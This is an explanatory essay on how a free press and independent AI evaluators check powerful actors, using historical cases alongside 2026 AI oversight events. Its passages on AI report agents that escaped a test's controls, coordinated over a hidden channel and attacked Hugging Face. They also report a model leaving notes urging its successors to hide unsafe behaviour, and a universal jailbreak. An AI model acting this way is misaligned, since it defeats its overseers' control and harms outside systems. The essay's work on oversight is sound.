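# When a free press and independent evaluators can check powerful actors

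## What an external check is and what it has to do

Governments and large companies hold most of the records of their own conduct. They decide what to record, who may read it, and what to tell the public when something goes wrong. An external check is a person or body outside an organisation that can find out what it does and report it publicly, so that misconduct has consequences. The press has long been the best-known example. Since 2025, a handful of small research organisations have begun to check frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, in a similar way.

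The definition excludes compliance departments, which can find out a great deal but sit inside the organisation, and consultants who report only to the board and so tell the public nothing. A columnist who works from press releases is also a weak check, since the organisation chose what went into them.

### Kinds of checker

Journalists collect documents and testimony, compare them with the official account, and publish what they judge to be important, without working to a fixed standard. An auditor checks an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard, as an accountant does with a company's books. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or examines its safety practices, often before anyone has agreed on a standard.

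In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. An audit can draw on both, and is meant to assure other people that the company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. They observed in January 2026 that most outside assessment of AI still relied on public information and on products that anyone could use.

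Adversarial evaluation is testing that tries to make a system or safeguard fail, instead of confirming that it works. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, a possibility that a hundred passed routine tests cannot rule out. An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, the company's term for detailed stress tests of safeguards, from independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a question about what a model can do.

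Access is the documents, systems, staff and places that a checker can see. Independence means that the examined party has no power over the checker's money, selection, staff or future work. Publication rights determine what the checker may make public and whose consent it needs, and redaction is the removal of passages from a report at the examined party's request. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. Employee-level access is access to internal tools, documents and staff roughly equal to that of the developer's own risk staff. Capture means that a checker serves the examined party's interests. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits.

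### The evaluators and the events of 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided and investigates cases in which they misbehave. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and its *Scheming research* page also lists tests for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even when those systems resist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models and their safeguards, often before release. Apart from AISI, these are small organisations, and most evaluators are nonprofits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report.

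In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. After OpenAI invited in staff from METR and Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same,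 but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of his promise. On September 29, six companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Why inside controls fall short

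Organisations watch themselves, and an internal reviewer usually sees more than any outsider could, but the people in charge may not get an accurate account. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees can have good reason to tell a superior what the superior already thinks, even when nobody in the firm wants to be deceived.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a simple model without the algebra. A boss wants to estimate some quantity X. An employee can work to obtain a signal S of X, and harder work makes the signal less noisy. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates reveal, the boss can judge the employee's report only against B. Closeness to B is then a fair sign of effort, since two careful measurements of the same thing tend to agree. But judging reports this way also gives an employee who can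 guess B a reason to shade the report towards it.

Suppose an engineer's tests put a safeguard's failure rate at 10%, and she suspects her manager expects 2%. She will look more competent if she reports 4% instead of 10%, but her manager will then know less than the tests revealed. In Prendergast's model, firms can protect honesty by giving up incentive pay, but they then lose the effort the pay was meant to induce.

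Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found the same tendency where employees compete for promotion. It appears when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions seem likely to hold for rare, serious failures, where managers have committed to a launch date and years may pass without an accident that would settle the matter. These models are theoretical and do not estimate how often people shade their reports, but they suggest that an outsider could add a second reading of X that does not depend on B. But an outsider whose next contract depends on the same manager has much the same incentive as the engineer.

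Even leaders who hear the truth may prefer not to disclose it. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, which pressures safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careful developer pays for its precautions while a rival can make similar claims after spending less. Under those conditions, disclosing a failure mostly helps competitors. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a company's statements are based on good access to its systems but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but still see too little to judge the risk.

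The Hugging Face attack is a partial example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone softened a report to please a superior. The team may simply not have passed on a puzzling observation, which is a different failure from the one Prendergast describes and perhaps a more common one.

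Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20. An internal alert on July 19 led to that discovery, so OpenAI's monitoring did eventually work, but three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

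### The four steps

An external check has to do four things in order: see the conduct, report it, convince others that the report is true, and bring about a consequence. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and the AI cases of 2026 include problems at each step.

When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds that the company had no obligation to listen to AISI anyway. METR had deep access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But in the public version of METR's report, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic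 redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

Whether readers believe an evaluator's report is harder to observe. They can seldom inspect the evidence, so they have to judge the evaluator, who may have relied on what the company chose to hand over. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and concede that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

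Some invented numbers bring out how the steps combine. Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole check succeeds is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

Now let one of the four fall to 10% and leave the others alone:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the chances multiply whatever their true values are. With one step at 10% and the other three at 80%, perfecting one of the stronger steps raises the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%, while raising the weak step to 20% doubles it. A checker can also gain nothing by improving one step at the expense of another. If an evaluator raises its chance of seeing the conduct from 10% to 80% but in exchange lets its chance of reporting it fall from 80% to 10%, the total is still 5.1%.

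The total chance that a check is completed also affects deterrence. If misconduct brings an organisation a gain G, and a completed check imposes a penalty L, the organisation benefits on average whenever G is larger than the chance of completion times L. To deter misconduct, the penalty has to be about two and a half times the gain if that chance is 41%, and nearly twenty times the gain if it is 5%. A second checker with the same 41% chance would raise the combined figure to about 65%, but only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, which isn't true of two newspapers that depend on the same frightened source.

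Evaluators also use a shorter route, more than journalists do, which is to report a problem privately to the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems before release that developers then fixed. A private report was enough, and nobody had to convince the public. This can prevent a good deal of harm, but it depends on the developer wanting to fix the problem. It helps least when the developer is unwilling, which is when an external check matters most.

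Much of the disagreement about external checks is about which step is weakest. Defenders of a free press distrust any access that the examined party can withdraw. People who want developers to agree to give evaluators access think outsiders otherwise see too little to say anything useful. Others want the law to set the terms, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Sceptics expect the checkers to end up serving the people they examine or publishing findings that change nothing.

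### The press and evaluators compared

Journalists and evaluators go through the same four steps, but from rather different positions. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though every row has exceptions.

| | Press | Third-party evaluators of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Often nobody: reporters rely on sources, leaks, public records and court files | The developer, usually under a contract with confidentiality terms |
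| Who pays | Readers, advertisers, owners and donors | Donors, governments or the developer, which may also supply free use of its models |
| Who decides on publication | Editors, within the law | The evaluator, but the developer commonly reviews the text and can withhold confidential material |
| What each can test | Official statements against documents and witnesses; products already on sale | Unreleased models, their written reasoning and their safeguards, within an agreed scope |

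OpenAI's published terms closely match the right-hand column. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline. METR is one of the assessors that take no payment from developers, though Wijk and colleagues accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the Hugging Face investigation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, but that METR approved the final text.

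The last row is the strongest argument for having both a free press and independent evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they act. No reporter could have run METR's experiments. But an evaluator with only a model and transcripts has no obvious way to learn that an executive overruled a safety team, unless its agreement with the developer covers that question or someone who was present decides to talk.

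## The case for a free press that needs no one's permission

People who rely mainly on the press to check powerful actors worry that whoever grants access has most reason to withdraw it when there is something to find. Reporters who never asked for access cannot have it withdrawn. They usually see less than an invited examiner might, and they see it late and in fragments, but the organisation under scrutiny has not chosen what they see. This view is much older than any argument about AI, and its defenders have mostly had governments in mind.

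### Publicity and the checking value

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, gave the classic argument in *An Essay on Political Tactics*. He wrote it around the start of the French Revolution as advice on how to run a legislature, and he wanted assemblies to publish their motions, speeches and votes. He reasoned that political power constantly tempts those who hold it, and that the most dependable check is knowing that the public is watching. A dishonest minister who hopes to win over a colleague or a judge can hardly win over everybody.

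Bentham considered the objection that most people are too busy or too ignorant to judge their rulers. He divided the public into those who ignore politics, those who borrow their opinions, and those who judge for themselves. Publicity, he argued, doesn't affect the people who ignore politics, but it gives those who judge for themselves better evidence, and their improved opinions then spread to the people who borrow theirs. He also argued that people will judge their rulers anyway, so secrecy only ensures that they judge badly. He allowed exceptions where disclosure would help an enemy, needlessly injure innocent people, or punish the guilty too harshly. Officials have relied heavily on the exception for helping an enemy ever since.

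Nearly two centuries later, the American legal scholar Vincent Blasi (1977), in *The Checking Value in First Amendment Theory*, based a reading of the First Amendment, the clause of the US constitution that protects speech and the press, on a similar idea. Lawyers had usually defended that protection with the "marketplace of ideas", the view that truth has its best chance of winning when opinions compete. Hindman (1992), in *First Amendment Theories and Press Responsibility*, traces this view to John Milton, John Stuart Mill and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Blasi's argument holds even if truth doesn't win in general, as long as exposure makes it harder for officials to abuse their office. Hammack (2009), in *Vincent Blasi*, describes the press in this theory as a conduit that carries information to voters so that they can judge the government and react.

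Bentham's and Blasi's reasoning can be combined into one argument:

1. People who hold public power face constant temptation to abuse it, and, as Bentham argued, they resist more often when they expect exposure.
2. Abuse of official power is an especially serious wrong, in Blasi's view, because the state can use lawful force on a scale that no private body can match.
3. Citizens can punish such abuse by voting, protesting or refusing to cooperate, but few of them have the time or means to discover it.
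4. Discovery therefore requires standing critics with enough money, skill and organisation to obtain what officials would rather keep to themselves.
5. Officials who can decide who investigates them, or what investigators may publish, will use that power against the critics most likely to expose them.

Conclusion: a society that wants to restrain its officials needs a well-resourced press that those officials cannot license, select or silence.

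Blasi's claim is about official power, so the argument does not automatically extend to companies. A payments company or an AI developer cannot jail anyone. Applying the argument to one requires the further claim that it holds enough power over outsiders to make its abuses comparably serious. That seems true of some companies and plainly false of most, and Blasi's reasons do not establish which companies those are, because they concern the state. Bentham's point about temptation applies to companies more easily, since a chief executive can fear exposure as much as a minister does.

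Well-funded critics may be unable to investigate whoever pays them. Zechariah Chafee was a legal scholar on the Hutchins Commission, which examined the American press in the 1940s. He complained that private owners controlled the press and did not represent the public. Hindman recounts that Chafee considered having the government break up large media groups, require newspapers to sell space to anyone who would pay a fair price, or help set up competitors where one owner had a monopoly.

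Chafee saw problems with nearly all of this. To break up the irresponsible groups, the government would have to decide which groups were irresponsible. To enforce a duty of diversity, it would have to decide whether the duty bound an openly partisan magazine as well as the *New York Times*, and then judge how editors selected and interpreted the news. He thought press responsibility was crucial but concluded that it had to remain a moral obligation. His reasoning supports the fifth premise because it shows that even a well-meant rule about how the press should behave gives officials power over the people who watch them.

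Hindman worries that theories such as Blasi's bring that lever back. Of the four theorists she compared, Blasi and Edwin Baker demanded far more responsibility of the press than Chafee and Thomas Emerson did, although one might have expected the reverse. If a newspaper deserves special protection because it checks officials, a newspaper that never checks anyone seems to deserve less, and a court that accepted the theory could start asking which newspapers qualify. Defenders of the press can answer that courts should protect the whole institution and leave its quality to readers and editors. I don't think the theory alone requires that answer, but Blasi's later work gives a reason for it. According to Hammack, Blasi argued in 1985 that judges should shape First Amendment law for the periods when governments are most able and most likely to suppress dissent. A test of which newspapers are responsible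 enough would do the most damage in those periods.

### What rulers learn from a free press

Officials hide things from their superiors as well as from the public. A ruler who silences the press may therefore lose the one source of news that his own officials do not edit.

China's Great Leap Forward is the standard example. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government pushed peasants into large communes and set extraordinary grain targets. Local officials who reported meeting the targets won praise, and those who did not risked being accused of disloyalty, so each level of the hierarchy reported higher yields than the one below. Late that year the government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes, which it later put at 200 million. The state collected grain based on the larger figure and kept exporting some of it in 1959 while villages starved. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million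 to 45 million.

This is close to the behaviour Prendergast modelled among employees, with a production target in place of the boss's rough estimate. Newspapers could have provided a second source of information, but the party's papers printed the inflated yields, some of them physically impossible. An official in Beijing who doubted his subordinates would have found their claims repeated in the news.

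Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that reporters spread early news of hunger from places that officials in the capital rarely visit, and that elected leaders who read it know voters may punish them for doing nothing. Sen noted that at the height of China's famine, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they actually had. He also quoted Mao telling party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leaders would not understand what was happening below them.

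Critics have challenged Sen's claim in several ways, most directly by looking for exceptions. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments and fairly lively newspapers, and both went through severe food crises. Sen's defenders reply that the death tolls are uncertain and far below those of the great famines, and that newspapers there hardly reached the countryside. These are fair points, but if every apparent exception is set aside because the famine was too small or the press too weak, the claim rules out less than it first appeared to.

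Another objection is that democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, and either could explain the pattern. India is the best answer, because it stayed poor for decades after independence. Under British rule, the Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million people. The government played it down until *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, printed photographs of the starving that August. Independent India had serious crop failures in Bihar in 1966 and Maharashtra in the early 1970s, and neither killed nearly as many people. But independence changed much more than the press, and large American grain shipments helped to feed India in 1966 and 1967. The comparison makes Sen's account more likely, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to newspapers.

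Ireland in the 1840s shows the importance of Sen's second reason. British newspapers reported the potato famine at length and Parliament debated it, but about a million people still died. Sen can point out that Ireland was not an independent country and that its poor had almost no influence over the government in London. If that is right, good information saves few lives when the people reading it have little need to act.

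Sen himself, with the economist Jean Drèze, pointed out another limit to what a free press can do. Ordinary undernourishment and disease killed so many more people in India than in China that every eight years or so the extra deaths outnumbered those in the Chinese famine. India's free press was good at raising the alarm about a sudden disaster but much worse at keeping attention on chronic hunger and disease.

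The information argument is weaker if Mao did not want to know. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him privately to criticise the policy. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's views, which gave local officials even more reason to inflate their figures. A newspaper might have informed Mao and changed nothing. But a published report would have been much harder to suppress than a private letter, and it would also have reached thousands of other officials, each of whom could otherwise suppose that only his own county was starving.

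Better technology did not solve this problem. Chinese governments now invite citizens to complain online, partly to monitor junior officials. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Chen obtained the internal communications between an agency that handled such complaints and the senior officials it reported to. Complaints that implicated lower officials, or people tied to them by patronage, tended not to reach the senior officials. Superiors who relied on the agency's summaries did not learn of these complaints, even though any citizen could have read them on the website.

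### Why a dictator might tolerate reporters

If the information argument is right, even a ruler who doesn't care about liberty should sometimes want a free press. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin worked out when such a ruler would want one.

The ruler in this account draws his income from what his country produces, which depends partly on how well officials do their jobs. He cannot watch them himself, so he needs someone to tell him which officials are competent and should be rewarded, and which should be dismissed. A secret police force could do this, but a small group of informants can agree with the officials they watch to deceive the ruler, who is then paying both groups. Free media are harder to corrupt in this way because an official would have to silence many reporters and witnesses at once.

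But a ruler who allows a free press cannot be its only reader. A citizen without newspapers knows that her own life is going badly, but not whether the cause is bad luck, a bad local official or a bad ruler, or how many others are in the same position. Free media let all citizens learn both things at the same time. Citizens who learn that the ruler is incompetent, and know that others have learned it too, can act together to remove him.

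So the ruler weighs better officials against a greater risk of losing power, and natural resources make that risk matter more. Oil brings in money whether or not officials are competent, so it makes holding power more valuable without much changing the gain from better government.

A simplified calculation, much cruder than the published model, makes the logic visible. Suppose the economy yields the ruler 100 with a free press and 80 without one, and a free press adds a 10% chance that he loses everything. With oil income N, he prefers the free press when

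0.9 × (N + 100) > N + 80.

A ruler without oil expects a payoff of 90 with a free press and 80 without one, so he tolerates the reporters. With an oil income of 100, he expects 180 either way. With an oil income of 200 and nothing else changed, he has more to lose. He now expects 270 with a free press and 280 without one, so he shuts it down.

To test the prediction, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin compared countries' press-freedom ratings with their oil wealth over time. They used country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at different times, so lasting differences in culture or geography could not produce the result. Media were less free where oil wealth was greater, and the relationship was strongest in non-democracies. It held when they controlled for economic development, level of democracy, country size and government size.

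This is decent evidence that oil harms press freedom, but weaker evidence about why. Oil money also pays for police and friendly newspapers, and a government funded by oil may face fewer taxpayers asking how their money was spent. Either could produce the same pattern even if rulers never considered their bureaucrats' incentives.

Defenders of the press can take some comfort from the theory, which explains how reporting can survive where nobody in power believes in it. But if a ruler tolerates the press because it is useful, it can disappear when a rise in the oil price makes it less useful.

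### Censorship by quantity in China

China's press has rarely looked entirely free or entirely unfree, although Egorov, Guriev and Sonin treat media freedom as all or nothing. In 2007 China held 29 of the 127 journalists in prison worldwide, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberties, ranked it 181st of 195 countries for press freedom. Yet some Chinese newspapers were producing serious investigative work in the same years. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) argued that this mixture could be deliberate. A regime can improve its government by allowing reporting on lower officials, and can adjust how much it allows as social tension rises or falls.

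Lorentzen's *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), an early draft of the theory, models a central government that oversees many officials, each in charge of one community. Some officials get a chance to engage in corruption that ordinary monitoring would miss. Corruption makes a community more likely to do badly, as do nationwide conditions such as slow growth. Reporters publish the names of communities that are doing badly, and the government punishes the officials in charge. The government also decides in advance how many bad reports to allow, and censors stop the rest.

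More reporting makes corruption cheaper to control. The penalty needed to deter an official equals his gain from corruption divided by how much corruption raises his chance of exposure. If a bribe is worth 10 and taking it raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the penalty has to be 100. If a freer press makes the increase 20 points instead, a penalty of 50 is enough. The smaller penalty saves money because some honest officials will also be penalized when their communities do badly for other reasons, and the government has to pay higher salaries to make up for that risk.

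The limit protects the government from revolt. Discontented communities will rise up only if they expect enough others to join. As long as reports stay below the limit, everyone can work out exactly how widespread discontent is, but once reports reach the limit, people know only that discontent is at least that widespread.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the share of discontented communities is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and a revolt's chance of success equals the share of communities that join. A discontented community joins if it thinks that chance is above 45%. Without censorship, revolts break out whenever more than 45% of communities are discontented, which happens a quarter of the time.

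If the censors stop bad news at 25%, a discontented community that sees reports reach that limit knows that the true share lies between 25% and 60%. Its own misery is some evidence that misery is common, so it leans towards the upper part of that range and estimates about 44.9%, which is just too low for it to revolt. With the limit at 30%, the estimate rises to about 46.7%, and discontented communities would revolt whenever reports reached the limit, which would be half the time. A government that wants the benefits of reporting without any revolt should therefore allow as much bad news as it can without triggering one.

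Lorentzen found that partial press freedom serves the government better than full freedom when both the danger of revolt and the ruler's spoils from office are large, and better than strict censorship when corruption is expensive enough. In the model, if people already expect conditions to be terrible, a total blackout cannot prevent a revolt. The government would do better to let honest reports of moderate discontent reassure them, but nobody would believe those reports because a government that could censor would have reason to fake good news.

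Chinese practice in those years resembled the model in several respects. *Southern Weekend* reported in 2000 that faulty blood-donation procedures had infected whole villages in Henan province with HIV, often with the collusion of local officials. In 2007 a television journalist exposed the enslavement of perhaps a thousand people in brick kilns, and after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake national magazines asked why so many schools had collapsed. Under an informal rule, reporters could expose low-level officials but not senior ones. The Central Propaganda Department would allow coverage of a scandal for a while and then order editors to follow the official line. One editor told Lorentzen that longer coverage tended to move from facts to causes. An investigative programme on state television reportedly had a limit on its percentage of negative stories.

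Other researchers have found that censors draw much the same lines. In a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, Shao (2018, *Dilemma of Criticism*) found that censors tend to tolerate criticism of the government's performance and block challenges to the party's leading role. A story that combined the two was far more likely to be censored. King, Pan and Roberts (2013, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*) collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before censors could remove them. Criticism of the state often survived, while posts that could bring people together did not, as one would expect if the censors fear coordination more than embarrassment.

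Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives and found that propaganda officials gradually banned fewer reports and steered more of them. Tai also found that officials did not apply this softer approach evenly across the system, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a single censor.

This arrangement lets the press act as a check only by permission, and its weakness is one that defenders of an independent press would predict. Reporters could expose the township official and the kiln owner, but not examine the people who decided what they might expose. Permission was also easy to withdraw. According to Lingua Sinica (2026), investigative reporting of this kind has become much rarer under Xi Jinping. In June 2026 the same newspaper, now usually called *Southern Weekly* in English, published a rare exception, about a township civil servant in Hunan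 who had drowned while fishing with a senior local official. A county inquiry had called the death an accident. Reporters used the dead man's messages, expense logs and money transfers to document systematic misconduct by the township's leaders, who were also low-level officials, like the one exposed earlier.

Lorentzen's theory offers two possible reasons for the retreat. In an extension of the published model, Lorentzen showed that a regime may allow the press less when citizens get more information from sources it cannot control, such as the Internet. Citizens then already know some of the bad news before they read the newspaper, so less of it is safe to print. The 2009 draft also implies that a ruler needs reporters less when he can monitor officials in other ways, and Xi has put great effort into the party's own discipline inspectors. Xi may also simply dislike criticism.

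### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed firms, in 2018. At its peak, investors valued it at more than €20 billion. The accounting firm EY audited it for about a decade and approved its accounts for every year through 2018. EY could inspect the books, question staff and ask banks to confirm balances. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* had none of these powers, but he began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015.

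In January 2019 McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma used documents from an insider to report that staff in Wirecard's Singapore office appeared to have forged contracts. In March the paper described visits to the addresses of businesses in the Philippines that supposedly processed payments for Wirecard. One address was the home of a retired seaman and his family. Anyone could have gone there without asking for permission.

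The German financial regulator, BaFin, acted against the company's critics. In February 2019 it banned investors for two months from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including the two reporters, on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard accused the newspaper of colluding with speculators and threatened to sue, and the *Financial Times* had to hire an outside law firm to investigate its own staff. The firm found no evidence of collusion. Prosecutors didn't drop the case against the reporters until September 2020, after the company had collapsed.

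In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard staff had inflated sales and profits. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to examine the allegations. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business that Wirecard said it did through partners. In June EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that two Philippine banks were supposed to hold. The banks said the documents about these deposits were fake. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

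The Wirecard case shows that official access is not enough to detect a fraud, and that it is not necessary for finding strong evidence of one. EY had access for years without detecting the fraud, while the reporters found strong evidence without any. BaFin's conduct also supports the fifth premise of the argument from Bentham and Blasi. If the reporters had needed a licence from BaFin, it is hard to believe that they would have kept it beyond April 2019.

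But the Wirecard case is weak evidence of how often reporters succeed where auditors fail. People know about Wirecard because it collapsed in public. Frauds that no reporter noticed are missing from the list of known cases, and so are false figures that auditors made companies correct before publication. One German regulator's mistake is also a poor guide to what regulators usually do.

EY's failure is also weaker evidence against access than it first appears, because EY did not use the access it had. The *Financial Times* later reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's cash to confirm the balance directly, relying instead on documents from the company and a trustee. The reporters were independent, but they needed an insider's documents to make their strongest accusations, and another seventeen months passed before they were vindicated.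 A question to a bank about a balance finally convinced the market, and EY, unlike the *Financial Times*, had the standing to ask it.

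## The case for evaluators admitted by agreement

Reporters tested Wirecard's story by visiting an address in the Philippines. Nobody can test an AI developer's account of a training run that way, because the evidence is on the developer's computers and in its staff's memories. Supporters of negotiated access accept that a company that lets evaluators in can also ask them to leave. But they expect outsiders who refuse those terms to learn of serious failures late, and often from the people harmed, as the public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face.

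### Evidence that only the developer holds

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing misses a lot. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a model that works against its developer could do serious harm in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

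OpenAI found that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol had started writing notes during its training that told its successors to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who had only the finished model would have had no obvious way to find these notes, and the public knows about them because OpenAI decided to publish the finding.

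Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect any reasoning that pointed towards it. An evaluator with only the finished model can run tests, but she needs the training tasks and the model's scores to learn what training rewarded. She also needs the logs of internal use to learn what the model did inside the company, and she must examine the monitoring system to learn whether anyone would have noticed.

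METR asked for similarly broad access in October 2026, when it proposed a method for assessing unreleased models and working out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Ideally, its researchers would have about the same access to code and computing systems, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One advantage of this standard is that nobody has to list the right documents beforehand. An evaluator with an employee's access who finds something odd in a training log can follow it into the code. If she works from an agreed list, she has to ask the company for anything else she needs, which reveals what she has noticed.

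Some of this evidence is dangerous to publish. A working method for getting round a model's safeguards proves that they are weak, but publishing it would also show others how to do it. Other records would help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for showing sensitive material to a few outsiders, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Bentham also allowed secrecy where disclosure would help an enemy, and officials have been able to abuse that exception partly because nobody outside could tell whether the danger was real. Evaluators who have read the withheld material can judge whether publishing it would be dangerous.

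### The September pledges

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and by how quickly AI was helping to build its successors. But outsiders can't easily see how fast a company is moving or what precautions it takes, so they would have little reason to believe a promise to slow down. Amodei therefore made embedded evaluators the first of his three steps. Each company would give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-level access. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

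Amodei's other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments. Both require others to agree, whereas Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, and it committed to doing so on September 12. Amodei also wanted governments to require other frontier developers to admit evaluators. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that laws can take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

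Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-level access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Thirty-three days after its pledge, Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun, and OpenAI named its assessors after 65 days. Legislatures seldom act that fast, and a law drafted in September would also have had to define employee-level access before anyone had much experience with it.

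Amodei expects competition to spread such practices. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Once a few had done so, he wrote, other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Altman's quick promise fits this account. But a company that wants the credit can match an announcement much more easily than it can give evaluators the same access, and recruits can only penalize a company for falling short if they can see that it has.

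### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, CNA reported on October 15 in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend.

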